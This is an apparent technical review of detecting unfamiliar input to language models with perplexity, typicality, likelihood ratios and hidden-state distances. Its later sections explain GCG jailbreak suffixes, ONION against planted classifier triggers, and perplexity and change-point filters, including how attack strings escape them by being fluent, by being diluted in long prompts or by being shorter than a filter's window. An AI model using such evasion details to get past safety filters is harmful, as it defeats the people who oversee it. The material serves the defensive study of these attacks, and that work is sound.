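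Text has its own version of the flat-coloured image. Imagine a meaningless string of 10 tokens pasted 30 times in a row. The first copy might cost 15 bits per token, but a language model soon picks up the repetition, and the remaining 290 tokens might cost 0.1 bits each. The mean is then about 0.6 bits, far below that of ordinary prose, for an input that hardly anyone would write. (Windowed perplexity, the highest score over short stretches, would catch the first copy.)

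### The typical set

An input can be both highly probable and abnormal. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. Heads has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits, so the average surprisal, or entropy, is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits per flip.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a mean surprisal of 0.15 bits per flip. This sequence is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with ten tails. But about 17 trillion sequences have exactly ten tails, so 13% of runs have that many and only about one in 38,000 has none. In 94% of runs, the coin lands tails between 5 and 15 times, which puts the mean surprisal between 0.31 and 0.63 bits. With 10,000 flips, the mean surprisal is between 0.45 and 0.49 bits in about 95% of runs.

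The sequences in this band form the typical set. For a tolerance $\epsilon$, it contains every sequence of length $N$ that satisfies

$$\left| -\frac{1}{N}\log p(x_1,\dots,x_N) - H \right| \le \epsilon$$

If $N$ is large enough, nearly all samples fall inside the typical set. For a coin biased toward heads, a run of all heads falls outside it because its surprisal is too low. Anyone who saw 100 heads in a row should suspect a different coin, but a detector that flags only improbable sequences would rate this sequence as the most normal one possible.

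*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) argues that the house numbers are an example of this. The model trained on CIFAR-10 gives them high likelihood but never generates images that look like them. The paper proposes flagging inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low.

Their test takes a batch of inputs from the same unknown source and measures the absolute difference between the batch's mean surprisal and the training data's mean surprisal, which is used as an estimate of the model's entropy. To see how much this difference varies by chance, the test also computes it for many batches of the same size, drawn from familiar data held back from training. It flags the new batch if its difference is larger than 99% of those differences.

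With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. It flagged 1% of CIFAR-10 batches, as intended. But it did badly wherever the likelihoods of the familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped. With another model, trained on clothing, it caught only 1% of batches of unfamiliar letters, even with 25 images per batch. It caught only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, which contains photographs similar to CIFAR-10's but in more categories, even with 150 images per batch.

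*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) criticises the test for needing a batch of inputs of the same type, but an operator usually has to judge one input at a time. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem object that the test uses the entropy of the familiar source and ignores that of the incoming one, so a foreign source can pass if its entropy and mismatch add up to the familiar source's entropy. For example, a machine that prints nine heads and one tail, over and over, scores exactly the coin's 0.47 bits per flip. The test therefore classes its output as typical of the coin, although the machine's entropy is zero and the whole 0.47 bits is mismatch.

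A single prompt is somewhat like a batch because it contains many tokens. But those tokens depend on one another, and familiar documents vary a lot in how predictable they are, so the band of normal scores has to be wide. Excess surprisal, which is surprisal minus the model's entropy at each position, is related to the test but doesn't replace it. In the example of the pasted string, the model soon expects another repetition, so its entropy and surprisal both fall and the excess returns to near zero. Comparing the string's raw mean surprisal with that of ordinary prose would show that the string is far too predictable.

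### Correcting for complexity

Serrà and colleagues tried to remove the entropy term for each input separately. They first showed that an image's simplicity strongly drives its likelihood. Starting from random noise, they averaged neighbouring pixels over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose with each step until the image was a single colour. Across a dozen datasets, the likelihoods that models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned to images had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with the images' compressed file size.

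Their score subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$ from the surprisal, both in bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

A compressor that spends $L(x)$ bits on an input implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-L(x)}$. The score is therefore a likelihood ratio between the compressor, which acts as a general-purpose model of images, and the trained model. It is high when the compressor predicts the input better. A flat-coloured image has a low surprisal under the trained model, but it compresses to even fewer bits, so the score correctly marks it as unfamiliar.

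For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950 and on flat colours from 0.024 to 1.000. It helped much less with photographs of similar complexity. On CIFAR-100, it raised Glow's AUROC from 0.582 to 0.736, but raised that of another model, PixelCNN++, only from 0.526 to 0.535. On another set of photographs, it lowered PixelCNN++'s AUROC from 0.642 to 0.589.

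The correction also depends on how good the compressor is. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that an image compressor brings in information about images that the training data doesn't supply. A general file compressor finds little repetition in a short prompt and has almost no information about language built in. Another language model is a more promising reference for text.

### Perplexity across domains of text

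Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested perplexity on summarisation and translation. Their summariser was a PEGASUS model fine-tuned on XSum, a set of BBC articles with short summaries. They gave it articles from other news publishers as a near shift, and informal stories and dialogues as a far shift.

They measured the perplexity of the summary the model wrote, given the article, not of the article itself, so their result concerns the model's confidence in its own output. The perplexities overlapped heavily across sources, and summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles had lower perplexity than summaries of the BBC articles the model had trained on. One failure they describe suggests how this can happen. The model often summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that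 can be highly probable but useless as a summary.

As an alternative, they used the network's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that it computes for each token on the way to its output. They averaged these vectors over the text and fitted a Gaussian distribution to the averages for 10,000 familiar examples. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new text lies from the centre of that distribution, taking into account how much the familiar examples vary in each direction:

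$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

where $z$ is the averaged vector, $\mu$ the centre and $\Sigma$ the covariance. They then subtracted the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to general web text, to get a relative distance. They also trained a simple classifier to tell the vectors of familiar text from those of web text. The AUROCs for telling each source from XSum were:

| Unfamiliar source | Perplexity of summary | Relative distance, article | Relative distance, summary | Classifier, article |
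|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail news | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 0.997 |
| Newsroom news | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.962 | 0.959 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Perplexity helped somewhat to detect the far shifts but did worse than guessing on the nearest one. It did even worse in translation, with AUROCs of 0.34 on computing texts and 0.36 on medical texts.

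The hidden-state scores had their own failure on legal texts, where the relative distance of the input had an AUROC of 0.389 and the classifier 0.485. The legal test set shared nearly half of its individual words with the training data, the largest proportion of any test set. But the model also translated legal texts better than the other unfamiliar ones, so an operator who cares about quality may not want an alarm for them.

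### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

The entropy of the source cancels if two models score the same text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, take a base model and a copy fine-tuned on some narrow kind of text, and compute

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}$$

A high value means that fine-tuning made the text less probable, or raised its probability less than it did for text of the familiar kind. For text from a source $q$, the average of the logarithm is

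$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log S(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{tuned}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$$

$H(q)$ has dropped out, so simplicity no longer gives a source an advantage. The motivation is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classical statistical result that the best test for deciding between two known distributions uses the ratio of their probabilities. Nobody knows the distribution of all unfamiliar text, so Zhang and colleagues use the base model as a substitute.

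Here are invented figures for a model fine-tuned on contracts, in mean bits per token:

| Text | Tuned model | Base model | Tuned minus base |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contract | 2.0 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| Recipe | 3.4 | 3.0 | +0.4 |
| Nursery rhyme | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

The nursery rhyme has the lowest surprisal of the three under the tuned model because it is famous, so it would count as the most familiar by surprisal alone. The difference in the last column, which is the per-token log ratio, separates the contract from the other two.

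Zhang and colleagues compared the ratio with raw likelihood on far shifts, where the whole domain changes, and near shifts, where the domain stays the same but the request belongs to a new category. They also tried it on spam, after fine-tuning on legitimate messages only. The AUROCs for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters were:

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Raw likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
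| Newsgroup posts | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Inference exercises (RTE) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant (ROSTD) | New categories | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| Requests to an assistant (SNIPS) | New categories | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | New categories | 0.821 | 0.917 |
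| Legitimate emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Legitimate text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

Zhang and colleagues liken the 0.008 to the house-number result, but they attribute it to text length. The likelihood of a whole text depends on the sum of its tokens' surprisal. A newsgroup post of 300 tokens at 3 bits each has 900 bits of surprisal, while a strange sentence of 20 tokens at 6 bits each has only 120. Perplexity removes this effect by dividing by the number of tokens, so the 0.008 is weak evidence that perplexity would fail as badly. On the near shifts, raw likelihood did fairly well.

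The ratio works if the unfamiliar input is ordinary language that the base model predicts well. Text-message spam often doesn't fit this assumption, because spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters. Both models assign misspellings low probability, so much of the signal cancels. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason raw likelihood did better than the ratio on this spam, although differences in message length could also have contributed. The ratio also works poorly on gibberish that both models predict badly.

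The ratio also worked poorly on short questions. For a model tuned on mathematics, the ratio of the question gave an AUROC of only 0.13 when the unfamiliar inputs were general yes-or-no questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the tuned model answer first and scored the answer. Asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, the model computed that 30 of the 50 states is 60% and answered "30". Using the ratio of the answer raised the AUROC to 0.61 for this model, and from 0.39 to 0.89 for a model tuned on law. Scoring the answer conditional on the question gave 0.75 for the mathematics model but only 0.13 for the law model.

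More fundamentally, the ratio measures distance from the fine-tuning data and not from everything the model has read. That suits a company whose assistant handles only insurance claims. It suits a general assistant much less, because its post-training data covers almost every kind of request and there is no narrow region to fall outside of. (Detecting training data uses a similar comparison with a reference model, for a different purpose.)

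### Distances between hidden states

If simple text can get a high probability even when it is unfamiliar, a model's hidden states may be a better way to detect unfamiliar input. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan et al., 2023) tested this with LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. It represented each text by the hidden state of its last token and measured its distance from familiar examples, using the Mahalanobis distance and a distance that depends only on the angle between vectors.

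Without any fine-tuning, both distances had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on far shifts at every model size. Each near shift split the categories of a set of banking or travel requests in half, so that asking for a bank transfer might be familiar and asking for a balance unfamiliar. On these near shifts, the AUROCs ranged from 0.89 to 0.94 for the three smaller models and from 0.95 to 0.98 for the largest.

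Liu and colleagues compared these distances with scores based on the probabilities the model gives to possible category labels as the next token. For newsgroup posts, the highest label probability gave AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.62 without fine-tuning, and 0.96 with the 7-billion-parameter model after full fine-tuning. They attribute the low initial scores to the models' inability to name the categories before fine-tuning. Label probabilities measure confidence in an answer, so we can't tell from this comparison how well the perplexity of the input would have done.

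A hidden state contains more information about a text's meaning than a single probability can. Using hidden states to detect unfamiliar input requires access to the model's internals and a sample of familiar texts for comparison. If that sample omits some kinds of familiar text, the method can mistake them for unfamiliar input.

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a typical set to safety. Its method trains on about 40,000 harmless prompts, with no harmful examples, and treats harmful prompts as out-of-distribution. Three separate sentence encoders each turn a prompt into a vector that represents its meaning. For each encoder, the method computes four measures of how the prompt's vector lies relative to its neighbours among the harmless prompts, then a final step flags unusual combinations of these measures. The method does not use the target model's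 own probabilities.

Results depended heavily on the test. With the better of two versions of the final step, the method's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.99 on six sets of toxic or hateful text, and from 0.58 to 0.96 on six sets of harmful requests and attacks. When set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar text, it also flagged 2% of harmless prompts on the easiest toxicity set and 88% on XSTest, the hardest of the attack sets.

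The high figures may overstate how well the method recognises harm. The harmless prompts are mostly instructions to an assistant, while much of the toxic text consists of social media posts and comments, so the method could succeed partly by distinguishing posts from instructions. Its AUROC was only 0.61 on BeaverTails, where the harmful text consists of questions to an assistant. But this difference in form can't fully explain the results, because the method reached 0.96 on AdvBench, which consists of instructions.

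Ganguly and colleagues also tried the relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues had found reliable for identifying text from a new publisher. It can still be useless for identifying harmful requests. On vectors from one of the sentence encoders, it scored between 0.56 and 0.65 on the toxicity sets and below 0.5 on every attack set.

### A change of style or a change of meaning

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes two ways text can be unfamiliar, which helps explain these results. In a background shift, the task stays the same but the style, genre or source changes, as when a model trained on film reviews from one website receives reviews from another. In a semantic shift, the meaning falls outside the known categories, though the wording may be just as plain as before, as when a banking assistant built to handle only transfers gets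 a question about mortgages.

"Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them" compared two kinds of detector on 14 pairs of English datasets. Scores based on a language model's probabilities were better at detecting background shifts, such as a change in style, while scores based on a classifier's confidence in its chosen label were better at detecting semantic shifts. Perplexity therefore mainly reflects style.

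Perplexity depends on the average surprisal of all the tokens in a text. Most tokens reflect the text's grammar, register and format, and only a few determine what it is about. Suppose a new topic adds 4 bits of surprisal to each of 5 tokens in a text of 100. The mean rises by 0.2 bits. A new dialect that adds 1 bit to every token raises the mean by 1 bit, even if the request is familiar. A cut-off on perplexity would therefore be much more likely to flag the dialect than the topic.

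The division isn't strict, since raw likelihood still reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.96 on Zhang and colleagues' near shifts, which were changes of meaning within one domain. New categories of request usually contain new words, and fine-tuning a model on a few narrow categories lowers the probability it assigns to those words. A general model without such fine-tuning is less likely to assign low probability to a mortgage question.

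Perplexity also doesn't reflect every change of style that a reader would notice. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) had models answer questions under odd restrictions, such as using no commas or never using the word "the", and then scored the answers with the corresponding base models. Full-length answers under these restrictions had only 1.15 times the perplexity of unrestricted ones for Llama and 1.51 times for Mistral, an increase of 0.2 and 0.6 bits per token. Surprisal is computed only for the tokens that appear, so leaving out a comma adds only the surprisal of the token that takes its place. Because models wrote these answers, their perplexity may also be lower than that of human prose under the same restrictions.

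On average, perplexity follows how common the wording was in the training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) checked this with OLMo, a model whose training corpus is public, and found that the perplexity of factual statements correlated strongly with how often their word sequences occurred in that corpus. The paper then used perplexity to measure unfamiliarity when studying how well probes of a model's internals separate true statements from false ones after rewording. Using word-sequence counts instead led to the same conclusions.

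This is good evidence that perplexity can rank groups of similar statements by familiarity. The statements are all of one kind, so they differ little in entropy. A poem and a software licence differ much more in entropy, so their perplexities can mislead about which is more familiar to the model.

### Does perplexity predict errors on unfamiliar input?

An operator often wants to know whether the model will handle an input badly, whatever the input's source. Ren and colleagues had people rate the model's summaries and measured how well perplexity predicted the ratings, using a rank correlation that is 0 for no relation and 1 for perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.256 on the familiar BBC articles but only 0.068 on unfamiliar chat dialogues, where an operator most needs a warning.

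Combining perplexity with a hidden-state distance worked better than using perplexity alone. With all sources pooled, perplexity had a correlation of 0.300 with the ratings, the relative distance of the summary had 0.385, and a simple regression on perplexity and the distances reached 0.422. Ren and colleagues suggest that perplexity reflects the ambiguity of the task and the distance reflects a lack of training data, which would explain why combining them helps.

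*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) reports that as a model trained, its accuracy and perplexity improved together on familiar data, but on shifted data, the saved version with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities. The paper attributes this to the model's rising confidence, the same overconfidence that harms calibration under shift.

A model can become more accurate and still look much worse by mean surprisal, as an invented example shows. An early version of a model answers 60% of questions correctly, giving the right token a probability of 0.7 on those questions and 0.2 on the rest. Its mean surprisal at the right token, over all questions, is 1.2 bits. A later version answers 70% correctly, giving the right token a probability of 0.99 on those questions and 0.001 on the rest, and its mean surprisal is 3.0 bits. The 30% of questions it gets wrong account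 for nearly all of that surprisal.

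## Do probability spikes expose machine-optimised attack strings?

Perplexity mostly reflects wording, so it is a poor way to detect new topics but a promising way to detect text that no person would write. Automated jailbreaking produces a lot of such text. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and since 2023 programs have been able to find jailbreaks by search. A typical one is a plainly worded harmful request followed by a suffix of about 20 strange tokens.

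### Why automated search produces gibberish

The best-known search program is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It starts from a placeholder suffix, repeatedly swaps single tokens, and keeps the swaps that make a compliant reply more probable. It does not select for readability, and unreadable strings far outnumber readable ones.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $2^{299}$ strings of 20 tokens. If ordinary text averages 4 bits of surprisal per token, only around $2^{80}$ of them look like ordinary text. A search that ignores fluency is therefore very unlikely to end on a fluent string.

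A language model's cross-entropy on a source is never lower than the source's entropy. A source that picks uniformly from 32,000 tokens has an entropy of about 15 bits per token, so its tokens average at least that much surprisal under any language model, which is a perplexity of 32,000 or more. Attack strings found by an optimisation search are not purely random, so their perplexity can be lower.

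For random tokens, perplexity is the best possible test. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) points out that it is the optimal statistic for deciding whether a sequence came from a uniform source or from the model. The reason is that the log-likelihood ratio between the two is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{uniform}}(x)}{p(x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} s_t - N\log|V|$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For a given length, ranking texts by this ratio is the same as ranking them by surprisal. The paper also tested 128 strings that a GCG-based search had produced for another purpose, to let a model's owner recognise copies of it. Perplexity under a small Llama model separated them almost perfectly from real users' chatbot queries.

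### The first filters

Perplexity filters are older than jailbreak searches. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used one to protect text classifiers against poisoned training data. An attacker plants training examples that contain a trigger, such as the meaningless word "cf". The trained classifier then works normally unless an input contains the trigger, in which case it gives the label the attacker wants.

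ONION removes each word of a sentence in turn and recomputes the perplexity with GPT-2. The suspicion score of word $i$ is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and $p_i$ the perplexity without that word. Taking "cf" out of "I really love cf this 3D movie" makes the sentence much more fluent, so "cf" gets a high score. ONION deletes every word above a cut-off before the classifier reads the sentence.

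Across three datasets and five kinds of attack, ONION reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean text by about one point. But it also deleted harmless words, most of them rare. "Soccer" scored 86.90 in one film review and the real trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in another, so any cut-off that caught "mb" would also have deleted "soccer". ONION was less effective when the trigger was a whole inserted sentence. On film reviews, it reduced that attack's success rate by 22 to 34 points, compared with 37 to 60 for single rare words, presumably because removing one word from a fluent sentence doesn't make the text much more fluent.

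In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of whole jailbreak prompts. They generated 1,407 prompts with the GCG search algorithm. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all had one above 200 except those that still ended in the search's placeholder, 20 exclamation marks. Those had a perplexity below 18 because repetition is easy to predict, but they didn't work as attacks.

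Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources and found some with ten times the perplexity of the attacks. The high scores came from single words and short phrases, especially with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's perplexity is 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The best cut-off that Alon and Kamfonas found for a plain perplexity filter was 997, so one extra letter would be enough to trigger a false alarm.

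To separate attacks from ordinary prompts that also had huge perplexities, they trained a small classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens. Those ordinary prompts were mostly very short, whereas an attack consists of a full request plus a long suffix. On the test set, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people, whose perplexity was like that of normal text. The high detection rate for machine-made attacks may not carry over to other attacks, because these all came from one program with one default suffix length, and the classifier could learn that format.

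In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) instead set the cut-off at the highest perplexity in a set of harmful requests with no suffix, so that the suffix, not the request, would trigger the filter. One version of the filter scored the whole prompt, while the other split it into chunks of 10 tokens and used the highest-scoring chunk. In tests with GCG attacks on five chat models, at most 1% on any model got past the first version and none got past the second.

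The two versions also flagged 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, averaged over the five models. The chunked version's rate ranged from 2.5% for ChatGLM to 16% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues thought that refusing about one harmless request in ten was untenable, but that the filter could still be useful if flagged prompts went on to further checks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that perplexities from different language models aren't comparable, so an operator has to choose a cut-off for each model.

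These catch rates are for attackers who didn't try to avoid the filter. Jain and colleagues also tested a search that penalised perplexity. With a small penalty, almost all the resulting strings passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack succeeded about as rarely as the request alone. GCG couldn't find strings that were both fluent and effective, but other methods can. In Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable strings but poorly against readable attacks.

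### How a long prompt hides a short string

A filter on the whole prompt also has the dilution problem described earlier, which the tests above hardly touched because the harmful requests were short. Suppose ordinary text averages $a$ bits per token and the attack string $b$ bits, and the string makes up a fraction $f$ of the prompt. If we ignore the effect of each part on the other's probabilities, the mean surprisal is

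$$\bar{s} = (1-f)\,a + f\,b$$

Suppose ordinary tokens average 4 bits of surprisal, attack tokens average 14 bits, and the filter's cut-off is an average of 10 bits, which is a perplexity of about 1,000. The filter catches the attack only if attack tokens make up more than 60% of the prompt, so a 20-token attack string escapes once the rest of the prompt is longer than 13 tokens. The blog post *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* also found this effect in practice when it repeated the GPT-2 measurements on longer prompts. As length approached 1,000 tokens, prompts with a real attack suffix became hard to tell from prompts with the placeholder.

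Computing perplexity in windows removes the dilution, but only if the window is no longer than the attack string. A 20-token window containing a 10-token attack string also contains 10 ordinary tokens, so the mean is 9 bits, below the cut-off. A 5-token window would catch the string, but would also flag a foreign name or a part number. A one-token window can flag any rare word.

Position also matters if the windows don't overlap. A 20-token string always fills at least one 10-token window, but a 10-token string fills one only a tenth of the time and otherwise straddles two. This may partly explain why, in Jain and colleagues' tests with the perplexity penalty, 10-token strings passed a 10-token window 32% of the time and 20-token strings only 17%. Overlapping windows solve the alignment problem, but the defender still has to choose a window length, and the attacker can change the string's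 length at will.

### Adding up evidence along the prompt

A method that doesn't fix the length in advance has to decide where the odd stretch starts and ends. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, give every token a label $c_i$, which is 0 for ordinary text and 1 for attack. They choose the labels that minimise

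$$\sum_{i} -\bigl[(1-c_i)\log p_{0,i} + c_i\log p_{1}\bigr] + \lambda\sum_{i}|c_{i+1}-c_i| + \mu\sum_{i} c_i$$

Here $p_{0,i}$ is the language model's probability for token $i$, and $p_1$ is the probability of any given token if the attacker picks uniformly from the printable ones. The $\lambda$ term penalises each switch between labels, and $\mu$ sets how readily the method labels a token as part of an attack.

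Hu and colleagues used $\lambda = 20$ and $\mu = -1$. Suppose there are 50,000 printable tokens, so that $-\log p_1$ is 10.8 nats. A token with a surprisal of 12 nats then favours the attack label by 12 − 10.8 + 1 = 2.2. Labelling a suffix as an attack takes one switch, which carries a penalty of 20, so it takes ten such tokens in a row to outweigh the penalty. A rare word on its own doesn't trigger the method. In the middle of a prompt, labelling it as an attack would take two switches, and its surprisal would have to be about 50 nats to outweigh the total penalty of 40.

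The filter perfectly separated 107 GCG attacks from harmful requests without a suffix, whether the scoring model was the smallest GPT-2 or the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The test was easy, though, because the attackers hadn't adapted to the filter and the negative examples were plain English sentences, without the code, misspellings and foreign text that cause most false alarms.

Statisticians call the general problem quickest change detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes it as a problem in which observations switch from one distribution to another at an unknown time, and a rule must detect the change as fast as possible while rarely raising a false alarm. A classical solution is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative.

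### A change-point detector for entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, run a CUSUM, a cumulative-sum test for sustained shifts, over the entropy of the model's next-token predictions. This entropy depends on the text so far, not on which token actually comes next, so a strange suffix can change it at every later position. They suggest that high entropy helps the attacker because it leaves more plausible tokens to choose from.

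The detector first estimates the typical entropy from the system prompt, which is the same for every user of a deployment. The baseline $\hat\mu_0$ is the median entropy over the system prompt's tokens. The scale $\hat\sigma_0$ is 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the entropies from $\hat\mu_0$. The constant makes the scale equal to the standard deviation if the entropies follow a normal distribution. For example, if a system prompt had five tokens with entropies of 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 9, the median would be 2.5 and the distances from it would be 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 6.5. The median distance would be 0.5, so the scale would be 0.74. The detector uses medians because an extreme value, such as the 9 here, has little effect on them.

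Next, the detector standardises the entropy $H_t$ of each token in the user's message:

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}$$

An entropy of 3.4 in the example becomes (3.4 − 2.5)/0.74, or about 1.2. The running total is then

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The slack $k$ is subtracted at each step to suppress small drifts, and the main experiments set it to 0. The detector raises an alarm at the first token where $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. It estimates that the suffix began just after $W_t$ last reset to zero.

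Suppose that the standardised entropies of five tokens are 0.2, −0.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.4, and that the threshold is 3:

| Token | Standardised entropy | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | Reset, since 0.2 − 0.5 is negative |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.5 | Alarm |

The alarm comes at token 5 and the estimated start is token 3. None of the five values is remarkable by itself.

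Real thresholds are much higher. Alshaalan and Rodrigues plot their results for Llama 2 with a threshold of 43.9, which 44 tokens in a row with an average of 1 would reach. Their plots show a steep climb for GCG strings, a slower one for more fluent suffixes, and frequent resets for harmless prompts. Very short strings may go undetected, since a string of 10 tokens would need an average of about 4.4 to reach the threshold. A long harmless document could cause a false alarm, because with no slack, an average entropy just 0.1 above the baseline would reach the threshold after about 440 tokens.

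### Results on prompts matched for perplexity

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested six open-weight chat models, each on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts. Five search methods produced the attacks. GCG produced 200, and most of the rest came from methods that also try to keep the text readable. Half of the harmless prompts came from a multilingual set of questions and half from a set of instructions.

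The harmless prompts were chosen to match the perplexity distribution of three of the more fluent attack methods, so plain perplexity was bound to do badly. Its AUROC of 0.46 on LLaMA-2-7B results from this matching and doesn't estimate how it would do on normal traffic. The test shows how much information is left once overall perplexity is the same.

The table gives AUROC and F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags). Flagging every prompt in a balanced test gives an F1 of 0.67, so that is the baseline. For windowed perplexity, Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens and kept the one with the best F1 for each model.

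| Model | Plain perplexity, AUROC | Best window, F1 | Best window, AUROC | Change-point detector, F1 | Change-point detector, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
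| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Windowed perplexity is the fairer comparison, and the gain over it is smaller. The gain is clear on the two Llama models and the larger Qwen model, but absent on Vicuna-7B, where a one-token window had the higher AUROC. The best window length was 1 token for two models, 10 for three and 15 for one, so an operator who uses windowed perplexity has to tune the length for each model.

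On LLaMA-2-7B, the alarm also came inside the suffix in every attack that set off the detector. These attacks made up 80% of the flagged prompts, and the other 20% were harmless prompts. With windows, between 17% and 46% of alarms came inside the suffix. However, the harmful requests were short, and a running total has little chance of reaching a high threshold within one sentence. A suffix at the end of a long document would be a harder test of placement.

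### Accumulation matters more than entropy

The title of the paper credits entropy, but its own ablation, an experiment that changes one component at a time, points elsewhere. On LLaMA-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran both the cumulative sum and a one-token window on both surprisal and entropy:

| Method | Surprisal, F1 | Surprisal, AUROC | Entropy, F1 | Entropy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | 0.874 | 0.918 | 0.818 | 0.878 |
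| One-token window | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.706 |

Switching from the window to the cumulative sum raised F1 by 0.14 with surprisal and 0.12 with entropy, and the best window for surprisal, 15 tokens, reached only 0.737. The gain therefore comes from accumulation. With the cumulative sum, surprisal scored 0.056 higher than entropy, so the detector would have done better on this model with surprisal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt can provide a baseline for it, which they think isn't possible for surprisal.

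Accumulating scores over many tokens makes a small, sustained shift easier to detect. Suppose a suffix raises the standardised score by 0.5 at each of 100 tokens, and the scores otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. At any one token, the shift is only half a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The mean of a 15-token window has a standard deviation of 0.26, so the shift is about two standard deviations, which chance alone will often produce somewhere in a long prompt. The sum over all 100 tokens shifts by 50 and has a standard deviation of 10, so the shift is five standard deviations. Real scores at neighbouring tokens are correlated, which makes the advantage smaller.

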